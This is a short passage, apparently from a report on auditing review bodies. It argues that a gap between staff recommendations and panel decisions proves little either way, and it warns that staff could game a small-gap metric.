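Even a large gap doesn't prove that staff did anything wrong, since they may have noticed a flaw in the tests that members missed. Auditors would need to read the reasons given by panels that changed their minds and check whether those reasons answer the evidence or just repeat the recommendation. The body also shouldn't reward staff for a small gap, because they could shrink it by sealing the result they expect the panel to reach and putting their real opinion in the issues paper.
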